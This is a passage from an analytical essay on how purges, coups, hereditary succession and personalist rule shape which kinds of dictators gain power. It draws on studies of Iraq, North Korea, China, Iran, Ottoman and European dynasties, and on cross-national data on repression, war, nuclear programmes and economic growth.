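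Coup leaders purge more, but not throughout their time in office. Sudduth argues that the difference should last if it arises because confrontational people lead coups. This is good evidence that opportunity matters, but it doesn't rule out character, because a ruthless but prudent ruler would also purge when it was safe. Rulers who had purged more often in the past were also more likely to purge again, which could mean that they had grown stronger or that some rulers are more inclined to purge.

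Failed coups create a similar opening. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda explain that a failed attempt warns the ruler that he has enemies inside the regime, and for a while makes the threat of another attempt less credible. About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed. In work with John Chin on the components of the personalism index, they found that after a failed coup, dictators were significantly more likely to make high office depend on personal loyalty. Dictators were also more likely to found a new party, though the evidence for that is less consistent. A failed coup may thus leave the ruler less constrained than before, and his bravest opponents dead or in exile.

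### Whom they remove

Researchers disagree on what counts as a purge. Some count only jailing or killing, while others include dismissals and demotions, as The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators* points out. Sudduth used a broad definition. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, used a narrower one, under which a ruler had to expel someone from the ruling body and strip him of every other powerful post. They followed 289 members of 32 juntas, politburos and similar bodies between 1948 and 2000, all serving under dictators whose coups had brought in new regimes. The dictators purged 31 of the 289.

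Goldring and Matthews reasoned that a new dictator needs military and security chiefs to deal with protesters and foreign enemies, so he would rather purge civilians. But a general who helped to plan the coup has already shown that he is willing to overthrow a government. The purge rates mostly fit:

| Member of the ruling body | Number | Share purged |
|---|---|---|
| Military or security, leading coup plotter | 82 | 17.1% |
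| Military or security, minor or no role in the coup | 114 | 3.5% |
| Civilian, leading coup plotter | 9 | 11.1% |
| Civilian, minor or no role in the coup | 84 | 14.3% |

Goldring and Matthews had expected civilian plotters to be at the greatest risk of being purged, but there were only nine, and dictators purged one. The gap between the two military groups remained after they controlled for time in office, past purges and differences between dictators, but it was statistically significant only at the looser 10 percent level. They also chose the 32 bodies for variety and available records rather than at random.

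Purges of this kind select against people with a record of overthrowing governments, but slowly, and most of the plotters remain. Despite a nearly fivefold difference in purge rates, leading plotters' share of the military and security figures fell only from 42 percent before the purges to 38 percent among those who escaped them. Three more rounds at the same rates would bring it down to about 28 percent.

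In *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, Goldring and Matthews (2021) similarly found that dictators were more likely to purge surviving members of the regime's founding generation, who have their own ties to colleagues and subordinates, than officials who joined later. Bokobza and colleagues (2022) found that after failed coups dictators tended to remove senior ministers and those in strategic posts such as defence, and to keep loyal veterans. In both studies, power and connections put officials in danger, so an official could be safer by being less important.

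Iraq shows how that can go wrong. After the coup of July 1968, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr became president, and two of the generals who had led it with him, Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash, took the defence and interior ministries. Within a few years al-Bakr had removed both. Saddam Hussein had played a small supporting part in the coup and commanded no significant forces, so Goldring and Matthews don't class him as a leading plotter. He persuaded al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was planning another coup. By 1979 the purges had removed the officers most able to stop Saddam. He replaced al-Bakr as president that year, and within weeks he had about twenty senior party members executed.

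A purge can also remove people who would have done more harm than their replacements. In 1988 Algeria's president, Chadli Bendjedid, dismissed the head of military security and other hardliners who opposed his economic liberalisation. A ruler's choice of whom to purge, like his choice of subordinates, partly reflects what he wants. Goldring finds in *Purges* that rulers purge to consolidate power, to punish disloyalty and to find scapegoats when the public is angry. People purged as scapegoats may share no trait with plotters except availability.

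### Making room for a new inner circle

Rulers also decide who fills the vacant posts. Goldring and Ward (2025), in *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*, argue that a personalist ruler preparing a handover builds a power base for his successor from people outside his own inner circle. These outsiders have few ties to colleagues who might help them seize power, and they would lose their new status if the successor fell. The successor governs with their help while he sidelines the old inner circle, and later turns on some of the outsiders too.

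North Korea offers an unusually good test of the first step. Kim Jong Il had done little to prepare a successor before he had a serious stroke in August 2008. The state news agency regularly named the officials who accompanied him in public. Its reports cover 1,573 events between July 1994 and November 2011 and name 230 officials, 161 of whom appeared at least twice. Military men had been closest to Kim before the stroke, so if he was building a separate base for his son Kim Jong Un, party officials should have begun to appear more often after it.

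Among the 161, party officials attended 2.8 percent of events on average before the stroke and 7.2 percent afterwards. Military officials went from 6.6 to 5.6 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. After accounting for other factors, a party official was about 71 percent more likely to attend an event after the stroke. No such rise followed 2004, when Kim's control seems to have been strongest, or the country's first nuclear test in 2006. Attendance is only a rough guide to power, since officials with secret work may stay out of sight, but the timing fits preparation for a succession.

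Kim's restraint towards the generals also fits. He was visibly ill, and attacking them might have provoked a coup, as Obote's move against Amin did. He promoted other people instead, which is safer than a purge when the ruler is weak.

Of the about thirty party officials whose attendance clearly rose after the stroke, eighteen held important posts in Kim Jong Un's first two years, including in the secret police, in propaganda and in the department that handles party appointments. Six others had fallen before Kim Jong Il died in December 2011. The regime executed one and removed another, three disappeared, and one died in suspicious circumstances. One of the eighteen was Kim Jong Un's uncle, Jang Song Thaek. He had already come back from a sentence of hard labour in 2004, and his nephew had him executed in December 2013.

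Someone who chose to stay obscure would have missed the important posts but probably lived longer. Those who rose were useful and had no independent support, and neither quality is much evidence of how they would treat people they didn't need.

### Xi's purges

Xi Jinping's purges have reached both his predecessors' people and his own. Early on they brought down Zhou Yongkang, a former security chief from an older generation of leaders, whom a court jailed for life in 2015. In September 2026 the authorities expelled two top generals. One was Zhang Youxia, whom Xi had kept on as a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission in 2022 even though Zhang was well past the normal retirement age. This looks like the sequence Goldring and Ward describe, though Xi was never an heir with a ready-made power base.

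The official charges against the generals were disloyalty and corruption. Ruberry reports that the accusation of forming cliques and factions was seen as unprecedented. In October the Central Committee endorsed decisions to expel 33 people from the party, including Ma Xingrui, a former Politburo member, and Liu Jianchao, who had run the party's international department. The meeting was attended by 279 members, including 117 alternates, down from 315 a year earlier. According to Loo, this was the lowest attendance at any such meeting in decades. Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore estimates that the party has expelled about a fifth of the committee's full members, which would be unprecedented since Mao.

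Chen thinks the endorsement prepares the ground for a fourth term and shows that the whole party backs Xi's campaign. He also takes the corruption seriously, because the people expelled had won promotion in 2022, after ten years of anti-corruption work. Anthony Saich of Harvard thinks Xi controls the centre but is frustrated with local officials who pretend to comply. These views are compatible. If many officials are corrupt, the charges can be true even if the choice of whom to investigate is political. Honesty would make an official safer in such a purge, but so would Xi's trust, even if the official were corrupt.

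General Zhang Shengmin, who joined the Politburo at the October meeting, is the only active member left on the military commission apart from Xi, according to the Associated Press' *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). Zhang had run the military's anti-corruption body. Investigating colleagues may help an official outlast them, at least for a time, but Stalin had his secret police chiefs Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov shot after each had run purges for him.

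Huang Qifan's career is another reason not to read too much into survival. As mayor of Chongqing he served under two party secretaries, Bo Xilai and Sun Zhengcai, and survived the purges of both. In October 2026 the authorities announced an investigation of him too, though a survey of survivors taken a month earlier would have made him look skilled at surviving purges.

The purge seems to reward officials still in their posts for appearing obedient. In January 2026 Xi warned against "two-faced" people who praise the leadership's instructions and then ignore them. But Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich told Loo that officials face punishment for both mistakes and inaction, so they document everything and report the numbers their superiors want. A campaign against two-faced officials can catch the clumsy deceivers and leave the skilled ones in place. That would make it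 harder to tell what any future leader, malign or benign, really wants.

### The survivors who relaxed repression

Purges do not seem to leave only the most ruthless people in power. Khrushchev outlasted Stalin, then denounced Stalin's terror in 1956, and his government released and rehabilitated large numbers of prisoners. Deng outlasted Mao, and under Deng the party cleared many victims of Mao's campaigns and gave ordinary Chinese far more freedom in their daily lives.

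Khrushchev and Deng both took part in repression, though. Khrushchev approved arrests on a large scale as party boss in Moscow and then Ukraine in the late 1930s. Deng helped to run the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, in which the party branded more than half a million people as enemies. People in their positions could rarely refuse. When the health commissar, Grigory Kaminsky, spoke against the secret police at a Central Committee meeting in June 1937, the police arrested him, and the regime later shot him. The clearest way a terror favours malign people is probably by removing officials who won't take part, since benign officials are more likely to refuse. But most officials of both kinds went along, so the effect on the odds may have been small. If one benign official in ten refused and no malign one did, the odds of a malign survivor would rise by about 11 percent.

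Much of the killing also had little to do with the victims' character. By Khrushchev's count, the regime arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934. A purge that kills malign and benign officials at the same rate doesn't change the odds that a survivor is benign. The vacancies then went to people who had been too junior to attract attention, whatever their character. Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, was young in 1937 and owed his early rise to such vacancies.

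Khrushchev and Deng are weaker counterexamples than they seem, because almost anyone might have relaxed repression after Stalin or Mao. In March 1953 the new Soviet leadership announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Its main sponsor was Beria, who had organised mass deportations and executions during the war. He could have backed it without being kind, because the camps were expensive and he needed allies. Suppose 30 percent of survivors are malign, and that 90 percent of benign successors and 60 percent of malign ones would ease repression after an extreme terror. Seeing a successor ease it then lowers the chance that he is malign only from 30 percent to 22 percent.

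Khrushchev and Deng also used force when they felt threatened. Khrushchev sent tanks into Budapest in 1956, and troops fired on striking workers at Novocherkassk in 1962. Deng backed the use of the army against the Tiananmen protesters in 1989. Both men were defending their regimes, so these decisions don't show what either would have done if he had been secure. Their reforms don't show this either, because both had to work with colleagues who remembered the terror and wanted it to stop. Khrushchev's colleagues could still remove him in 1964, whereas Stalin's had lost that power by the time the worst of his killing began.

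## What kind of ruler does hereditary succession produce?

Khrushchev and Deng reached the top by surviving purges and then defeating rivals. A ruler's child can get there without doing either. If birth alone decides who rules, the heir should be closer to average in both ability and ruthlessness than the winner of a power struggle. But birth seldom decides alone, because fathers choose among their sons, officials may reject the choice, and in some dynasties brothers killed each other for the throne.

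### Why officials accept a ruler's son

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that a son is the safest heir a dictator can have. Any heir has a motive to overthrow the ruler, but a son is usually decades younger than his father and can expect a long reign even if he waits. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) quotes Tullock as writing that "the son is wise to simply wait for his father to die". A brother or a general of the ruler's own age has less reason to wait, because he may die first.

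A son also suits the officials around the ruler. If they want to avoid a fight over the succession, the eldest son is an obvious choice, because several colleagues may be plausible successors. A young heir can also reward the officials for longer.

Other relatives have been more dangerous. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (Brownlee 2007) mentions that Rafael Trujillo's brother plotted against him in the 1930s and that Hafez al-Assad of Syria survived a coup attempt by his brother in 1983. In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang overthrew an uncle eighteen years older than him, so a large age gap does not guarantee that the younger relative will wait to succeed.

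Brownlee tested Tullock's argument on 258 postwar autocrats who were not monarchs and had ruled for at least three years. He found 22 cases in which hereditary succession was a real possibility. In seven of them, the ruler came before the ruling party. Five of those rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the other 15 cases, the party came before the ruler, and only three sons took office. Predicting that a son would succeed if the ruler came before the party, and that someone else would otherwise, would have been right in 17 of the 22 cases, or 77 percent.

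Brownlee argues that officials whose party has already chosen one leader know how to agree on another, so they have less need to turn to the ruler's son. That is plausible, but a ruler who builds his own party is probably stronger than one who rose through an existing party, and so may be better able to impose his son. Twenty-two cases are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

These successions are rare. Sons took over from eight of the 258 rulers, or about 3 percent. Brownlee left out Haiti, where François Duvalier's son became president at nineteen. Since that count, sons have also taken over in Gabon, Turkmenistan, Cambodia and elsewhere. Such successions are rare partly because many dictators lose power before they can hand it on and some have no son of a suitable age.

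### Iran's choice in 2026

Iran's supreme leadership passed from father to son in 2026, although the office is not formally hereditary. American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader since 1989, on 28 February. Just over a week later, state media announced that the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who elect the leader, had chosen his second son, Mojtaba, aged 56 (Miguel 2026, *Irán elige a Mojtaba Jamenei como nuevo líder supremo*). Bombs had hit the assembly's offices during the selection. Mojtaba had never held a government post, though observers believed he was second-in-command in his father's office, according to Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*.

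Tullock's argument fits this well, since officials under attack had a strong reason to agree quickly on an obvious name. Brownlee's pattern fits less well, because the clerics already had a tested way of choosing a leader from outside the ruler's family. When Ayatollah Khomeini died in 1989, the assembly passed over his son Ahmad and chose Ali Khamenei. This time it used the same process to choose a son.

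It is still unclear how much the new leader decides. *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was running the country in July. The new leader missed his father's main funeral ceremonies and did not send even a written message, according to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026). *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) cites Israeli officials, who are not neutral, as saying that he is badly wounded. It also cites former intelligence figures who think the Revolutionary Guards may now dominate key decisions. *Why Tehran Is Suddenly Building Mojtaba Khamenei's Religious Credentials* (Oghbai, 2026) reports that the clerical establishment was still trying to build his standing in December, but it was written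 for an exiled opposition group, so it is not neutral either.

If these accounts are right, the heir's character may matter less than that of the commanders around him, who rose to their positions in other ways. Officials may prefer a son as successor because his name can hold the regime together while he depends on them for everything else.

### What an heir has not had to do

Marginal Revolution's *Are autocratic successors less fierce?* (2005) lists another hypothesis, which the economist Bryan Caplan attributes to Tullock, that hereditary monarchy does not select for love of power. Later monarchs should therefore be less fierce than the usurper who founded the line. A malign eldest son is as likely to inherit as a benign one, so succession by birth does not filter for or against malign rulers.

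A ruler's son is not a random member of the population, though. Personality traits are moderately to highly heritable, according to *Nature vs nurture* (1998). If genes account for half of the variation in a trait, a child should inherit about a quarter of one parent's distance from the average, because half of the child's genes come from the other parent. Treating malice in the same way gives

$$p_n = \bar{p} + k^n\,(p_0 - \bar{p})$$

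where *p*₀ is the chance that the founder is malign, *p̄* is the malign share of the population, *k* is the part of the difference that passes to each generation, and *n* is the number of generations since the founder.

Suppose a founder has a 30 percent chance of being malign, roughly the figure for the survivors of three filters in the earlier example, and 5 percent of the population is malign. If *k* is a quarter, the founder's son has an 11 percent chance of being malign and his grandson just under 7 percent. If growing up with such a father raises *k* to a half, those chances rise to about 18 and 11 percent. Nobody has measured *k* for malice, but unless it is close to 1, the chance that a dynasty's ruler is malign should fall back towards the population rate within a few generations.

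Growing up at court might make an heir a harsher ruler or a milder one. He sees that his father's methods work, and he may never meet anyone who can refuse him. But he may also be less fearful than a man who had to fight for power, and less inclined to see every colleague as a threat.

Ability should also drift back towards the average, because the founder had to beat capable rivals to take power and his son did not. Good tutors and early responsibility may make up part of the difference.

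A ruler's choice of heir can undo much of this. Under the same assumptions, with *k* at a quarter, each son of a malign ruler has a 29 percent chance of being malign. If such a ruler has three sons and picks a malign one whenever he can, the chance that his heir is malign rises to 64 percent, assuming the sons' characters are independent of each other given their father's. A benign ruler who could judge his sons accurately would lower the chance of a malign heir by choosing among them.

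Officials can also keep a benign heir from ruling, since those who committed crimes for the father will resist a son who might put them on trial. Such an heir may have to hide his intentions until he is secure in power, or give them up.

### When brothers compete

Some dynasties limited the throne to one family but let its members fight for it. In the Ottoman system that Dominic Ricottone's wiki describes, a prince left at twelve for a remote province, where he gained experience of government. When the sultan died, the first prince to reach Istanbul took the throne, and he usually had his brothers killed. Some princes didn't wait for the sultan to die, including Selim I, who forced his father to abdicate in 1512 and then killed his brothers.

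This contest rewarded military and political skill, and it removed any prince who was unwilling to kill his relatives. Suppose five brothers each have a 10 percent chance of being malign. The next sultan has a 10 percent chance of being malign if birth order decides, and a 41 percent chance if a malign brother always beats benign ones. The 41 percent figure is an upper limit, because a benign prince also had reason to kill brothers who might otherwise kill him.

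In the seventeenth century the Ottoman dynasty largely stopped killing its spare princes and confined them to the palace instead. This removed most of the reward for ruthlessness, but it also deprived the princes of training to rule. Ibrahim, who became sultan in 1640, had spent most of his life confined and expecting to be executed. He ruled so erratically that his officials deposed him eight years later and had him strangled.

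### Safer thrones, mixed rulers

European dynasties mostly settled on primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits. Kokkonen and Sundell compared it with the alternatives in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. In some, nobles elected the monarch, usually from the royal family. In others, the throne passed first to the ruler's brothers, in order of age.

| Who inherits | Monarchs | Lost the throne to domestic rivals | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
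|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Elected ruler | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Oldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

The middle column includes monarchs whom domestic rivals murdered or forced to abdicate, as well as those who died in civil wars. Primogeniture became common later than the other two systems, so calmer times could explain part of the gap. But when Kokkonen and Sundell compared periods within the same state and controlled for a general time trend and other factors, a monarch's risk of losing the throne was still about 66 percent lower under primogeniture than under election.

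They also found that monarchs succeeded by a brother were about four times as likely to have lost the throne as those succeeded by a son. Part of that gap arises because a rival who overthrows a king rarely hands the crown to the king's son, so the finding supports Tullock's point about patient sons less strongly than it seems to.

Primogeniture also seems to have prevented wars, a benefit that doesn't depend on the heir's character. Ken Opalo's blog post *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* quotes the summary of a study of 28 states over 800 years, which used monarchs' natural deaths to isolate the effect of a succession. The study found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, but that wars of succession declined drastically once hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

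However, nobody chose a hereditary ruler for their ability to govern. Primogeniture regularly put children on the throne (OUPblog, *The perennial problem of succession*, 2022). Kokkonen and Sundell found that states that adopted it were at first more likely to lose their monarch to a foreign enemy, and that the pattern reversed only after two or three centuries. They suggest that inexperienced and inept monarchs were to blame. Because reigns were longer, subjects also had to live with a bad king for longer.

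Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, measured how much a monarch's ability mattered. They started from grades that the American biologist Frederick Adams Woods published in 1913. Of 339 rulers in 13 states, he rated 123 as clearly capable, 128 as clearly incapable and 88 as neither. If these grades are even roughly right, heredity produced rulers of every quality. But Woods also graded how well each state did, so he might have rated a ruler as capable because the country prospered.

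To get around this, Ottinger and Voigtländer needed something that affected a state's fortunes only through its ruler's ability. They used inbreeding, which lowers cognitive ability on average. The usual measure of inbreeding is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor, which is 6.25 percent for a child of first cousins and 25 percent for a child of siblings. Royal families married their relatives for generations without knowing it was harmful.

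Carlos II of Spain, who came to the throne in 1665, was the son of an uncle and niece. That alone would have given him an inbreeding score of 12.5 percent, but earlier marriages between relatives raised it to 25.4 percent. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, who became king in 1759, had a score of 3.9 percent. Woods rated him highly, and Spain flourished.

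Across 238 monarchs, Ottinger and Voigtländer found that a one-standard-deviation increase in inbreeding lowered ability by about 0.3 standard deviations. They then estimated the effects of ability using only the differences that inbreeding explained. A ruler one standard deviation abler than another expanded the state's territory by about 16 percent more during his reign and its urban population by about 14 percent more. The results held when they used only the inbreeding hidden in earlier generations, which the ruler's parents could hardly have taken into account. Where parliaments or other bodies limited the monarch, his ability made almost no difference.

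Abler monarchs also tended to improve law and order and general living conditions, and they took part in fewer international wars, so their subjects probably gained on the whole. Taking a neighbour's cities is not evidence of benevolence, though. In 1906 Woods had graded royals on their morals as well, which is about as close as anyone has come to measuring benevolence. But he was trying to show that virtue runs in families, and his grades are a poor basis for statistics because they are one man's moral judgments of people long dead.

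### Why might heirs govern better?

More recent data suggest that hereditary rulers can do well despite this lack of selection. *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (Besley and Reynal-Querol, 2017) studied national leaders in 197 countries between 1874 and 2004, and counted a leader as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had been head of state. About 6.4 percent of leaders were hereditary. On average, they took office at 42 and stayed for 11.5 years, while other leaders took office at 53 and stayed for 5. Hereditary leaders were also less likely to have a college degree.

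Where constraints on the leader were weak, the economy grew about one percentage point a year faster under hereditary leaders than under others, but there was no clear difference where constraints were strong. "Weak" means anything below the top score on a seven-point scale, so it covers some governments that were far from absolute. Besley and Reynal-Querol warn against treating the result as causal. They controlled for fixed differences between countries, but an oil boom, for example, might both raise growth and help a royal family stay in power.

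They explain the pattern by a bargain between the ruler and the people who can remove his family. He governs well, and in return they let his child succeed him, even if the child is unpopular. Let *B* be what the succession is worth to him, *c* the cost of governing well, and π the chance that his child would be popular enough to succeed anyway. He keeps his side of the bargain if

$$(1-\pi)\,B > c$$

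Suppose *B* is 10 and *c* is 3. If the ruler's child has a 50 percent chance of succeeding him even if he governs badly, governing well gains him 5, which is more than *c*, so he does it. If the child's chance is already 80 percent, governing well gains him only 2, so he doesn't.

Besley and Reynal-Querol found some support for this, since hereditary lines were more likely to end after years of poor growth. But the bargain depends on the ruler's interest in his own family and on other people's power to reject his child. It doesn't require him to care about anyone else, and a ruler certain that his child would inherit would have no reason to keep it. The growth figures are therefore evidence of how heirs behave under pressure, but only weak evidence of whether they are benign in the sense used here.

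### Three heirs and the hopes for them

A dictator's son may not be milder than his father, though observers have often expected him to be. Bashar al-Assad was training as an eye doctor in London when his elder brother, the intended heir, died in a car crash in 1994. On the day their father died in June 2000, Syria's parliament lowered the minimum age for a president from 40 to 34, Bashar's age. His government released hundreds of political prisoners and let discussion groups meet, but within about a year it had arrested leading members of those groups. In 2011 his forces fired on protesters, and hundreds of thousands of people died in the war that followed. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and he fled to Russia.

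Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, which led some commentators to hope that he would open up North Korea. He purged his father's officials and kept his father's prison camps. In 2017 two women killed his exiled half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, at Kuala Lumpur airport by smearing a nerve agent on his face. South Korea and the United States blamed the North Korean government.

Many foreign admirers took Mohammed bin Salman for a liberal reformer when King Salman made him crown prince of Saudi Arabia in 2017. He curbed the religious police, and the kingdom let women drive. But he had also led the Saudi intervention in Yemen since 2015, and in late 2017 the authorities detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen. American intelligence agencies concluded that he approved the 2018 operation to capture or kill the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, though he denies ordering it.

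These cases show that youth, foreign schooling and a taste for reform are poor guides to how an heir will rule. They are a weaker test of the theory that heirs are less ruthless, because two of the three men were not heirs by birth order. King Salman passed over older sons, and so did Kim Jong Il, who passed over two. A Japanese chef who had worked for the Kim family wrote that Kim Jong Il considered one of them, Kim Jong Chol, too soft. If that is true, Kim Jong Il was selecting for ruthlessness, which the theory assumes hereditary succession does not do.

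Assad is the hardest case for the theory, since he was the next son in line and had shown little interest in power. He also inherited his father's security chiefs, many of whom could expect prison or death if the regime fell, and by 2011 he was in danger himself. Fear might explain why he fired on protesters, but it less convincingly explains the torture of thousands of prisoners who could no longer threaten him.

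Three notorious heirs are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember heirs who ruled badly. Chiang Ching-kuo had run the secret police for his father in Taiwan, but as president he ended martial law in 1987 and ruled out a family succession. In Singapore, Lee Hsien Loong, the son of the country's first prime minister, handed the office to someone outside the family in 2024.

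Even a complete list would leave wide uncertainty. If four of the eight sons in Brownlee's data had ruled brutally, the true share for such heirs could plausibly lie anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent. A high share also wouldn't prove that inheritance caused the brutality. Kim Jong Un took over a system of camps that his grandfather had built, and Assad's father had crushed a revolt in the city of Hama in 1982 by killing thousands of people. A fair test would compare each son with a general or party boss in the same office, but that comparison isn't possible in Syria or North Korea because the sons took power instead.

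## Do personalist rulers do more harm, and is selection the reason?

Political scientists can't observe how Syria or North Korea would have fared under a different ruler, but they can compare hundreds of dictatorships. Most of these comparisons classify rulers by how much power they hold, not by how they gained it. They can therefore show whether personalist rulers do more harm, but we need other evidence to tell whether worse people become personalist rulers.

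### Repression

In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (2020), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues used data on degrees of personalism and found that repression increases as a dictator concentrates power. The personalism index includes violence against officers, which may also be counted as repression, but officers are a tiny share of the people a state can mistreat, so this overlap probably explains little of the result.

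Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, offer one explanation. A dictator who fills the security forces with relatives, clansmen and other loyalists can rely on them to fire on protesters, because they would lose more than career officers would if he fell. These loyalists may fight badly and gather poor intelligence, but dispersing an unarmed crowd mainly requires obedience.

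Loyal security forces can also make repression harder to see. Major nonviolent uprisings occur in fewer than 4 percent of years under autocratic rule, and nearly 60 percent of autocratic regimes have never faced one. Chin and colleagues expect them to be rarer still where the ruler personally controls the security forces, since organisers have less room to prepare and others are too frightened to join. In Turkmenistan in July 1995, the authorities broke up protests of a few hundred people before they could grow. A ruler whose subjects are that frightened may not need to kill many of them, so death counts can understate how repressive he is.

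A regime's type also affects how it represses people. *The Grim Reaper* (Alemán 2021) used experts' ratings of five kinds of repression to study communist and military dictatorships in 121 countries between 1946 and 2010. Communist regimes restricted speech, association and foreign travel more than other autocracies did. Regimes in which the military had more say over who held the top post tortured and killed more opponents without trial.

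Full military involvement made killings worse by about 0.6 points on a roughly six-point scale. Communist rule had no clear effect on killings, but it tightened travel restrictions by about 2.1 points on a similar scale. When Alemán compared countries with themselves over time, both kinds of regime were associated with more killing, military regimes (7.3 points) more than communist ones (5.2 points). But those estimates are about as large as the whole scale or larger, so only their order means much.

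Alemán attributes the pattern to how far each regime reaches into society. A communist party runs the trade unions and civic associations, so it hears about dissent early and can stop it without much killing. Generals who have just taken power lack those links and use terror instead. Chile's military regime murdered or disappeared 3,197 people. Cuba's revolutionaries shot about 600 without due process in 1959 and later imprisoned large numbers, but disappearances there have been almost unknown since.

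### Wars and nuclear weapons

Early studies of war used the Geddes categories, which give each regime a single label for its whole duration. These studies found that single-party regimes were somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies and that personalist regimes were more prone to conflict, as Peceny and Butler recount in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (2004).

Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, separated two things that those labels combine: whether other members of the regime can punish the leader, and whether those members are civilians or officers. The study counted how often each kind of regime started a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force against another state. Civilian regimes whose elite could punish the leader started disputes no more often overall than democracies. A junta restrains its leader less because officers are more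 inclined than civilians to see force as a solution, and a personalist ruler has nobody to restrain him.

Weeks also argues that personalist systems tend to select leaders with traits that make them more likely to use force. A higher rate of disputes doesn't establish that selection is the cause, because an average person whom nobody could stop would also start more disputes than one who had to persuade a politburo.

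In the 2012 draft of *Making It Personal* (published in 2014), Way and Weeks report that personalist regimes were substantially more likely than all others to seek nuclear weapons, and that this held under several ways of dating nuclear programmes. Researchers had long agreed that regime type hardly mattered, because democracies and autocracies pursued the weapons at similar rates. Way and Weeks argue that this comparison hid a difference among the autocracies. Fewer than twenty states have ever made a serious attempt, though, so the result depends heavily on a handful of countries such as Libya, Iraq and North Korea.

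A nuclear programme is expensive and invites sanctions, and other people in the government may want the money for something else. A personalist ruler can overrule them. He may also have more to gain, because a bomb protects his regime as well as his country. The United States invaded Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, but did not invade North Korea. Way and Weeks note that North Korea sped up its programme after Saddam Hussein fell. The motive here is fear, which a benign ruler could share. But there is some sign of selection too. Other political scientists have found that leaders who once took part in a rebellion were significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons in office, and rebellion is one of the ways to win power in a struggle.

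### Growth

Personalist autocracies have also grown more slowly. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) reports that average annual growth from 1961 to 2010 was 2.4 percent in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth a year makes a country 64 percent richer after fifty years than it would otherwise be.

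Raw averages could mislead if poor or unstable countries are more likely to get strongmen. Blattman and colleagues therefore estimated

$$y_{ct} = \beta_A A_{ct} + \beta_P P_{ct} + \sum_{j=1}^{4}\gamma_j\,y_{c,t-j} + \delta_c + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

where *y* is the logarithm of income per person in country *c* and year *t*, *A* is 1 for any autocracy, and *P* is 1 only for a personalist one. The terms δ and τ remove fixed differences between countries and shocks that hit every country in the same year. The four earlier values of income allow for slumps that come before a change of regime and may help to cause it. The coefficient β<sub>P</sub> is then the cost of having a personalist autocracy instead of an institutionalised one.

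They repeated this with six measures of personalism:

| How the regime counts as personalist | Change in income in the first year | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler's control of offices and freedom from party and army | −1.0% | Yes |
| No branch of government can veto policy | −0.9% | Yes |
| Geddes regime type | −0.6% | No |
| Yearly index from the Geddes data | +0.1% | No |
| No formal constraints on the executive | +0.1% | No |
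| Power concentrated in the presidency | +0.2% | No |

The eventual effect is larger than the first-year figures, because lower income this year also lowers income next year. If the four γs added up to 0.95, for example, the loss would eventually reach twenty times its first-year size.

Blattman and colleagues conclude that whenever autocracies as a whole grow more slowly than democracies, the personalist ones account for the difference. Institutionalised autocracies did about as well as democracies on every measure. Their conclusion is weaker than the claim that personalism reduces growth, since four of the six measures show no clear growth penalty. The estimate for the Geddes regime types becomes larger, and usually significant, with other sources of income data. But an unpublished analysis of leaders from 1967 to 2015 found that personalisation raised growth in autocracies by up to 4 percentage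 points five years after it began.

The measures disagree partly because they hardly measure the same thing. The two based on the Geddes data, one a lifelong label and the other a yearly score, correlate at only 0.43, and most other pairs correlate at around 0.2. The six measures more or less agree that Pinochet's Chile was personalist, but they disagree about Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs.

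Slow growth is also a poor measure of malice, because kindness and economic skill don't always go together. In looking for the causes of the growth penalty, Blattman and colleagues also examine outcomes closer to people's welfare. With the veto measure, personalist autocracies had fewer children in school and higher child mortality than institutionalised ones. With the measure based on control of offices, the clearest differences were lower private investment and lower productivity, which could arise simply because investors fear a ruler who can take their money.

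### The largest death tolls

So far the evidence mostly favours institutionalised autocracy, but party regimes presided over some of the worst disasters of the twentieth century. The famine after Mao's Great Leap Forward probably killed around 30 million people, though estimates range from about 15 million to more than 45 million. The Soviet famine of the early 1930s killed at least 5 million, and Stalin's secret police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. The Khmer Rouge under Pol Pot caused between 1.5 and 2 million deaths in Cambodia.

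Idi Amin's regime in Uganda, a standard example of personalist rule, may have killed up to 300,000 people, far fewer than died in China's Great Leap famine. Population explains part of the difference. The famine killed perhaps 5 percent of China's people and Amin's regime up to 3 percent of Uganda's. In Equatorial Guinea, Francisco Macías Nguema ruled without a strong party, and common estimates put the deaths at 20,000 to 50,000 out of about 300,000 people, a larger share than in China. But the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth or more of all Cambodians, so population can't explain all of the difference.

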